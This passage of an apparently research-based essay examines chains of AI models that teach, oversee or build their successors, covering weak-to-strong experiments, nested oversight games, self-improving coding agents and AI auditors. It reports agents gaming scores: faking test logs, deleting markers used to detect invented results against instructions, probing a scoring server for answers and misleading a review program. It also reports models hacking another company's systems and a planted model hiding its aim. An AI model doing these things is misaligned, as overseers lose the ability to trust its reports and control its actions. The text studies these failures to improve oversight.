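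Suppose the first teacher scores 40%, and the next three models would score 50%, 60% and 70% if trained on ground-truth labels.

| PGR over a gap of one size | PGR over the whole gap | Last student, one large step | Last student, three small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 43% | 58% |
| 10% | 10% | 43% | 46% |
| 20% | 50% | 55% | 50% |

In the first row, the first student recovers 40% of the gap between 40 and 50 and scores 44%. The second also recovers 40% of the gap between 44 and 60, and the third scores 58%. In the last row, PGR rises with the gap, and one large step works better than several small ones.

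The middle row does not quite fit the explanation. When PGR is the same at every distance, small steps should still help a little, because each teacher is better than the one before. They did not help in reward modelling, where PGR was about this low. A preliminary experiment could easily miss such a small gain. But the calculation also assumes that a student trained on faulty labels teaches as well as a model trained on correct ones, and there is reason to doubt that.

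### A chain with filtered labels

*Trust Functions* reports a chess chain from Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, to Qwen3-14B. Each student trained on 50,000 puzzles. In the filtered chain, these were the puzzles whose labels a trust function rated most likely to be correct. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unfiltered step from 0.6B | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
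| Unfiltered chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| One filtered step from 0.6B | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| One filtered step from 8B | – | – | 46.1 |
| Filtered chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Ground truth | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The filtered chain's advantage over a single filtered step from the smallest teacher grew at each stage, from 1.5 points to 2.1 and then 4.1. About half of the final 4.1 points could come from the larger teacher at the last step, since an 8B teacher outside the chain produced a student that scored 46.1%. Without filtering, the chain added only one point for the largest student.

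The last student also scored 8 points higher than the same model trained on ground truth. As with single steps, the choice of puzzles may account for much of that difference. The chain used only Qwen3 models. Single filtered steps worked less well with the larger OLMo2 students, so a chain of OLMo2 models might give much weaker results.

If the chain passed through every Qwen3 size in the paper (0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters), it had four links. Each link probably used correct answers, since each new teacher needs its own trust function, fitted to puzzles with known answers. The researchers chose chess for the chain because there were enough puzzles to do this repeatedly. They had also trained the first teacher briefly on 10,000 labelled puzzles.

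The method does not need many correct answers. For the smallest teacher, a trust function had an AUC of 0.76 when fitted to 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000, and 0.96 with 50,000. But the paper acknowledges that the method needs some correct answers, so the chain depended on people with an answer key.

### A mathematics chain that lost to a single step

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested chains on mathematics in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* and found no benefit. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained only the smallest with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. It then taught a larger model, which taught a still larger one. Each student wrote its own solutions, and training rewarded it for tokens to which its teacher gave a higher probability than the student did.

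| Last student | One step from the smallest teacher | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7B | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14B | 77.7% | 76.8% |

These are the students' best scores during training. The differences are small enough that a single run could be misleading, but all five chains did worse than the direct step. Three more chains also did worse, using a method like Feng and colleagues', in which the reward depends on how the teacher changed during its own training. Longer chains ended with slightly lower scores than shorter ones.

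The intermediate teachers were better at mathematics than the first one. The 1.5B student scored 53.0% and the 0.5B model that had taught it scored 39.8%, yet the 1.5B model was the worse teacher for the 3B model. Bao and colleagues found a similar reversal outside the chains. The 7B student reached 73.8% when taught by a 3B model taken partway through its reinforcement learning, and 77.5% when taught by a fully trained 1.5B model, even though the 3B teacher had the higher score (66.0% against 63.6%). A predecessor that chose its successor by test score could therefore pick one that is worse at training the next generation.

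Bao and colleagues favour the explanation that a teacher's better score helps only if the teacher has learned something the student has not. Goel and colleagues explain weak-to-strong gains in much the same way. A student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%, because each has learned things the other has not. In the mathematics chains, only the first teacher had learned from correct answers. Each later teacher could pass on what it had learned from the previous one, perhaps incompletely, along with whatever its own pretraining added.

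The filtered chess chain did receive new correct answers along the way, which may be why its gains accumulated. But its task and training method also differed, and Burns and colleagues' chess chain improved without new correct answers at the intermediate steps.

Bao and colleagues also found that whenever a student's accuracy fell late in training, the reward from its teacher kept rising. That reward alone would have made the decline look like progress. The researchers could choose the best version of each student to pass on because they had the test answers.

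### Calculating the chance of nested oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues study a chain in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one that may resist. If the supervision succeeds, the stronger system becomes the trusted supervisor of the next system. They call this nested scalable oversight, and estimate its chance of success from games between a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it.

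Models receive Elo ratings, as chess players do, for each role in each game. If the Houdini's rating exceeds the Guard's by d points, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Engels and colleagues then relate these ratings to a model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. For a chain, they divide the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini into equal steps, and multiply together the Guards' chances of winning at each step.

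Suppose a Guard scores 700 points higher in a game than a Houdini of equal general ability, and each role's game score rises by one point for every point of general ability. A Houdini 1,000 points more capable than the first Guard then leads it by 300 points in the game.

| Steps | Chance that every Guard wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 6 | 76% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 20 | 63% |

Each extra step makes every contest easier but adds another chance to fail. In this example, six steps work best. If the game favours Houdinis instead, extra steps only lower the chance of success. For example, if a Houdini has a 200-point advantage at equal general ability and the total gap in general ability is 300 points, one step succeeds 5% of the time and two steps about 1%.

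Engels and colleagues estimated the real ratings in four games. The table gives the chance of success with the best number of steps when the final Houdini is 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help identify a hidden enemy by discussion and vote | 13.5% |
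| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

In Debate, the game that looks best, a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The best number of steps also depended on the game. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the best number rose with the difference in ability, because Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from general ability, and two steps were best only within a middle range of differences, beyond which one step was best.

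A Guard does have to judge a system that may be stronger than itself, which a weak-to-strong teacher never does. But Engels and colleagues ran only single games and calculated the results for chains from them. The calculation assumes that a defeated Houdini becomes a trustworthy Guard, but finding a backdoor in a program doesn't change the model that wrote it. The models were also told to play villains, and their success in that role may be weak evidence about a system with harmful aims of its own. These percentages are better read as an illustration of how failures multiply than as forecasts.

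### Ten links at 95 percent

Suppose a chain has ten links and each holds with probability 95%. If the links are independent, the whole chain holds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For the whole chain to hold with probability 95%, each link would have to hold with probability 99.5%. In a chain of a hundred links, each would need 99.95%.

The same arithmetic applies when people repeat a whole process. If nested oversight failed 10% of the time and a company repeated it once a year, the chance that it had never failed would fall to one half after about six and a half years. Engels and colleagues call this period the control half-life.

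In practice the links are unlikely to be independent, so the chain could hold more or less often than independence would imply. If each of ten links fails 5% of the time, the chance that all ten hold is about 60% when failures are independent, but it can be anywhere from 50%, if no two links ever fail together, to 95%, if every link fails in the same circumstances. Models from one family, trained on similar text, could plausibly share many of their failures, and the chain would then hold more than 60% of the time.

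The chain can also hold less than 50% of the time, because a link tested alone, with a sound teacher, may be less reliable in a chain. If each handover leaves small faults that make the next one harder, reliability might fall by one percentage point per link, from 95% at the first to 86% at the tenth, and the chain would then hold only 37% of the time. The mathematics chains give some reason to expect this, since their intermediate teachers taught worse than their scores suggested. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real dependencies between steps could either compound errors or reduce them.

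### Mistakes that stay in the line

Multiplying probabilities also assumes that each link either holds or fails, but a student can be reliably right about some things and reliably wrong about others. In the earlier example of ten groups of cases, the first student corrected its teacher's scattered mistakes but copied those in two groups that the teacher always got wrong. Suppose this student now labels the same kinds of cases for a second student.

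| Model | Scattered mistakes | Systematic mistakes | Accuracy | Agreement with its teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 240 | 200 | 56% | – |
| First student | 0 | 200 | 80% | 76% |
| Second student | 0 | 200 | 80% | 100% |
| Tenth student | 0 | 200 | 80% | 100% |

The second student has no scattered mistakes left to average out, so it neither gains nor loses accuracy, and its PGR is zero. The tenth student is still right about the same eight groups as the first and wrong about the same two. Treating 80% as the reliability of each link would therefore be misleading, because it would imply only an 11% chance that all ten links work.

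The labels would not reveal this. If the first student compared the second student's answers with its own, all 1,000 would match. A predecessor that treated agreement as a sign of a good successor would be most confident when the chain had stopped correcting errors.

A chain can destroy evidence that a later student could have used. Suppose the first teacher is right on only 40 of the 100 cases in some group, and 35 of those 40 are in one half of the group. The first student treats all 100 cases alike, so it gets them all wrong. A larger model that can tell the two halves apart would get 50 cases right if it learned directly from the first teacher, but none if it learned from the first student. This is one way a teacher with a higher overall score can produce a worse student, though nobody has shown that it explains the mathematics results.

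Intermediate models can also help with the mistakes a teacher would miss. Yang and colleagues compared teaching Mistral-7B directly from a weak model with teaching it through every available model of intermediate size. Their "deception score", which measures how many of a student's new mistakes fall in cases the student knows and its teacher does not, was consistently lower with an intermediate model. They suggest that the intermediate model knows some of the cases the first teacher doesn't, which leaves fewer that only the student knows. The first teacher still can't check those cases, so it would have to rely on the intermediate model to supervise the student correctly on them.

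Bao and colleagues warn that a chain may amplify the effects of a teacher's biases and unsafe habits even as task accuracy improves. None of these chain experiments measured whether an aim carried over from one generation to the next.

### What keeps the experimental chains on course

When proof-based agents approve successors with weaker theories, each successor can prove less than its predecessor, which limits the length of the chain, but the first agent can calculate this loss in advance. As long as the theories are sound, every approved action will achieve the goal, however late in the chain it comes. The experimental chains have no such fixed limit, and their scores may rise from one model to the next. But a mistake can enter at any step and persist, and PGR does not show how many more steps will go well.

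Each student in these chains is a separate model, pretrained largely on human writing, so it can bring in knowledge that its teacher never had. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which this knowledge is the source of the student's gain over its teacher. In that model, pretraining gives the student a difficult general skill, and the teacher adds an easier specialised one. Too much training on the teacher's data can make the student forget the difficult skill.

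Bao and colleagues saw a loss of this kind. They had the half-billion-parameter teacher write solutions, and trained the 14B student to imitate them for one pass before the usual training. The student's accuracy fell by 32 points, to about its teacher's level. Its best score afterward was still 19.4 points below that of a student that skipped this stage. Fresh pretraining can therefore limit drift only if training on the teacher's solutions leaves what the student learned from it largely intact.

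The task stays the same as well. Every model in the chess chains has to find the best move, which an answer key records. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) varies the material more. After each round, the trained student becomes a teacher, and the researchers select new pairs of videos whose quality this new teacher can tell apart but an older model cannot. Every model is still learning to judge video quality, though. A line of general-purpose agents would also meet new kinds of tasks, on which an earlier agent's instructions might be unclear or wrong.

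Finally, people supply correct answers during the process, either to fit a trust function or to choose which version of a student becomes the next teacher. Researchers could measure how much a chain depends on these answers by supplying them only at the first link and having each later model select its own labels. To test the fourth condition, they would also need to let each model decide whether the next one should take over, and compare that decision with the answer key only afterwards.

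## Successors built by AI systems

In the weak-to-strong chains, the teacher supplied only labels, and people made the other choices. An AI system building its own successor could make every choice itself. It could set the successor's size and design, write or select its training data, choose what to reward, and write both the tests that determine whether the successor is ready and the software that monitors it in use.

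A builder therefore knows far more about its successor than a weak-to-strong teacher knows about its student. It still knows less than Deep Blue's programmers knew about Deep Blue, because someone who trains a neural network chooses the data and rewards but has to infer which aims the network has learned.

The same control can hide the builder's mistakes. Suppose the builder misclassifies one kind of unsafe program as safe. If it writes both the training labels and the test answers, its successor can learn the mistake and get a perfect score by repeating it.

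Control over pretraining data would also make the mimicry Demski warns about more likely. A builder that wrote much of its successor's pretraining data would be training it to repeat the builder's answers, including the wrong ones.

### How much of the work AI systems do

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026), an article on the company's filing for a stock-market listing, reports that the share passed 90% in September. Anthropic also says in the filing that it increasingly uses Claude to run experiments, generate training data, and automate evaluations and safety audits.

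In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them.

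Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgment about what to do next. Staff found 129 moments in research sessions where a person had chosen a poor next step, and had models suggest one using only what was known at the time. Another Claude model, which was given the session's outcome, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the person's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. People still choose most of the goals, and these results give some reason for that.

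OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can complete well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed that month that it had paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

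The companies reported all these figures, some of them in a document for investors. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could allow them to check the figures.

People supervise this work but see little of it directly. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Software screened every action beforehand, making more than a billion decisions that month and blocking over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Employees are more involved in the sessions they run themselves. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic study in which agents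 spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

### Changing on proof and changing on test scores

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would need no outside supervisor to approve its changes to itself. It contains a description of its own code, environment and goal, and a program that searches for proofs. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search, but only after proving that making the change now is worth more than continuing to look for a better one.

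A change that meets this standard doesn't need a trial run if the machine's axioms about its environment are true. But such proofs are impractical for complicated software, and the Löbian obstacle also limits which rewrites the machine can approve.

Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They started with a simple coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read and edit files. The agent edits this software, but not the language model, to make a new version, which attempts a set of programming problems. Versions that can still edit code go into an archive, and higher-scoring ones are more likely to become parents of later versions. The archive also keeps weaker versions, because some have better descendants.

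After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the problems in the researchers' sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better editing tools and the ability to generate several solutions and choose among them.

Zhang and colleagues also report that some versions faked test results. An agent that had run no tests would write a log that made it look as if its tests had passed, then treat the log as evidence that its code worked. The researchers tried to use the same process to remove this fault, by scoring agents on how rarely they invented tool results. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented results, although the researchers had told it not to.

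A predecessor should want to prevent that last change, because it left the fault in place and removed the means of finding it. A Gödel machine whose goal included truthful logs would have had to prove that the change served that goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed only a better score to accept the change, and people found the problem by reading the code.

### Agents that improved weak-to-strong training

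AI agents have also worked on weak-to-strong training itself. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise PGR. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The two models' main task was to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. The agents proposed methods, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. They had no answer key, but they could submit a student's predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back the PGR.

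Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. This is a large improvement, but the agents could make unlimited submissions, so they were partly selecting methods that happened to suit the test questions.

One of the agents' methods, which had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.78, combines the teacher's label with the student's own prediction, according to how reliable the teacher seems on similar examples. Suppose the student gives reply A a 0.7 probability of being better, and the teacher labels B as better but is right only 60% of the time on such examples. The odds for A are then (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.6), or about 1.56 to 1, a probability of 0.61. The student trains on that probability, which still favours A. The method then uses the trained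 student to re-estimate the teacher's reliability and repeats the process.

When Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The larger model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences too simply. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method did carry over to other tasks when used on the small models, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Another method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

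The agents also found ways to raise PGR without improving weak-to-strong training. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and instructed the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Agents also recovered correct answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR went up. The researchers had not predicted any of this, but they detected and disqualified these entries. Anthropic concludes that people will have to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

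In this study the builder, Opus 4.6, was far more capable than either model it worked on. It could study the student in detail and understand the student's tasks, so it did not need Vingean reflection. A predecessor with a smarter successor would have the same tools but would be the less capable of the two.

### A weaker model that trained a stronger one

Anthropic's researchers have since made one attempt in the harder direction. Most of the experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) again have a strong builder and weak models. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method could train a model for about half an hour. The agents saw a score based on several benchmarks,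 which was zero if results on any benchmark failed to improve.

For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers had proposed methods for seven of the behaviours, and for those the agents' best method beat the best human proposal. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

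The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The two models score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The early version had received some training in good behaviour but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. It received the trained model's scores on Petri, an automated audit that puts a model in situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

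This is closer to Vingean reflection than a weak-to-strong experiment is, because a weaker model shaped a stronger one's behavior and not just the accuracy of its answers. The evidence is still limited. Sonnet 5 had been trying to satisfy the same audit that measured the result, so some of the gain may be specific to that audit. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The gap between the models was also very small, and the experiment did not require Sonnet 5 to report whether it trusted the result. People chose the audit and set the conditions for a solution to count.

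As in the earlier study, the agents sometimes cheated. The researchers confirmed this in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, the training data copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None became a reported result, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

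### AI auditors and planted flaws

Developers already rely on AI systems to examine new models. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes automated audits in which Claude models question the new model and grade its behaviour. Staff also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such an opportunity to influence its own evaluation.

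When an auditor finds no flaws in a model, that is reassuring only if the auditor usually finds flaws that are there. Researchers can measure how often it does by planting a flaw. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave an AI investigator a model that they had trained to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, and to hide that it was doing so. A single investigation identified this hidden aim 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the rate to 42%.

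Finding one planted aim doesn't show how often auditors find flaws in general, and auditors have improved since 2025. But if an auditor finds a certain flaw 42% of the time and never reports one that isn't there, and half of all candidates have the flaw, a clean report lowers the chance that a candidate has it only from 50% to about 37%. A predecessor would need a much better auditor before a clean report could justify handing over important work.

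A model may also behave well because it recognises an audit. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any solution that made the stronger model more likely to notice it was being tested. This precaution only works if such awareness can be measured, which could become harder with a model that is better at concealing it.

### Whether tests on small steps are enough

Those who favour repeated testing can point out that each new model can be only slightly stronger than the last, so no predecessor has to trust a vastly smarter system all at once. People and earlier models test the new model, give it limited work, watch what it does and correct the faults they find before building the next. Deep Blue's team worked this way, and so do the companies that now train AI systems. The results of Chen and colleagues support this approach for faults that someone has already described and can measure. The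 approach also works on actual neural networks, to which none of the tiling theorems applies.

The opposing argument is that tests only show how a successor behaves in cases like those tested, and that a successor is most useful in other cases. Even in familiar cases, ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand. Over a billion decisions, about as many as Anthropic's agents made in August, that limit would still allow a million failures. To lower the limit to a thousand failures, the model would have to pass about three million tests without a failure.

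Errors in the research itself are a further problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a series of AI agents, each helping to align the next, could fail even if none of them sabotages the work. Much alignment research involves tasks without a clear standard of success, on which neither people nor agents can reliably find mistakes. An assessment of the next agent could therefore be convincing but wrong, and everyone would go ahead with confidence. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic raises the related possibility that today's rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors.

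Small steps help against faults that grow gradually, because each generation gives people a chance to notice them. Small steps help less if every generation shares a blind spot, or if a fault appears only above some level of ability. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of failure may have no benchmark, perhaps because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. They also expect alignment progress to slow when failures appear only in work that lasts for days, because each experiment will take much longer.

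A theory of trust is meant to explain why good behaviour in tests should continue outside them, but it currently can't do this for any real system. So although the case against relying on tests is strong, it doesn't provide a better way to approve a successor. It is a reason to keep successors on work that people can check, and to treat a long record of passed tests as weaker evidence when the work changes.

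### An experiment closer to the problem

Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which failures will appear in the next generation, using only what was known about the current one. Past generations would supply the training cases. These forecasts would be advance judgments about a successor, and an experiment could also have a weaker model act on them.

Suppose experimenters prepare 20 models, all stronger than the model that will judge them. Ten are sound, and ten have planted defects, such as inserting faults into code when nobody seems to be checking or losing on purpose when the stakes are high. All 20 do equally well on ordinary tests. The judge can question them, read their training data and give them tasks whose results it can check, but it has no answers for the harder tasks that the accepted models will do later.

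The judge then predicts how each candidate will behave on those tasks and accepts or rejects it. The experimenters run the candidates only after the judge has decided, then compare the outcomes with its predictions. The experimenters should also ask the judge to predict individual actions. If it can predict nearly all of them, the experiment doesn't involve Vingean reflection.

Counting correct decisions would be a poor way to score the judge, because accepting a defective successor can do much more harm than rejecting a sound one. A scoring rule could, for example, add 1 point for each sound model accepted, subtract 10 for each defective model accepted, and give 0 for each rejection.

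| Judge | Sound models accepted | Defective models accepted | Correct decisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 10 | 50% | −90 |
| Usually right | 9 | 2 | 85% | −11 |
| Cautious | 4 | 0 | 70% | 4 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The judge that is usually right does worse than one that rejects every candidate. With these values, a judge should accept a candidate only if it is more than about 91% sure that the candidate is sound. To score well, a judge would therefore need to estimate accurately how reliable its own judgment is.

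To test whether trust can extend over several generations, the experimenters would have an accepted model judge another 20 models, each stronger than itself. Some of the planted defects should affect only how a model judges successors. For instance, a model might do all its own work well but approve successors that share a particular fault. The experimenters would let each line of successors continue for several generations without correcting it, and would run many lines, since one could succeed by luck. For comparison, they could run other lines in which successors were chosen only by test scores, or in which the judge had the answer key.

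A last experiment could have the judge help build its successor rather than choose among finished models. The judge would write training data for the successor, as Sonnet 5 did for Opus 4.8, and then decide whether to hand over to the trained model. If it accepted its own work more readily than equally good work by others, that would be a reason for caution about letting builders approve their own work.

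No one appears to have published this experiment, although researchers have tried its parts separately. Combining them would be expensive, mainly because each generation needs many capable models with known defects. Planted defects may also be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, or differ from them in other ways. Experimenters could partly allow for this by including older models whose defects were discovered only after release, as long as the judge had not read about those defects.
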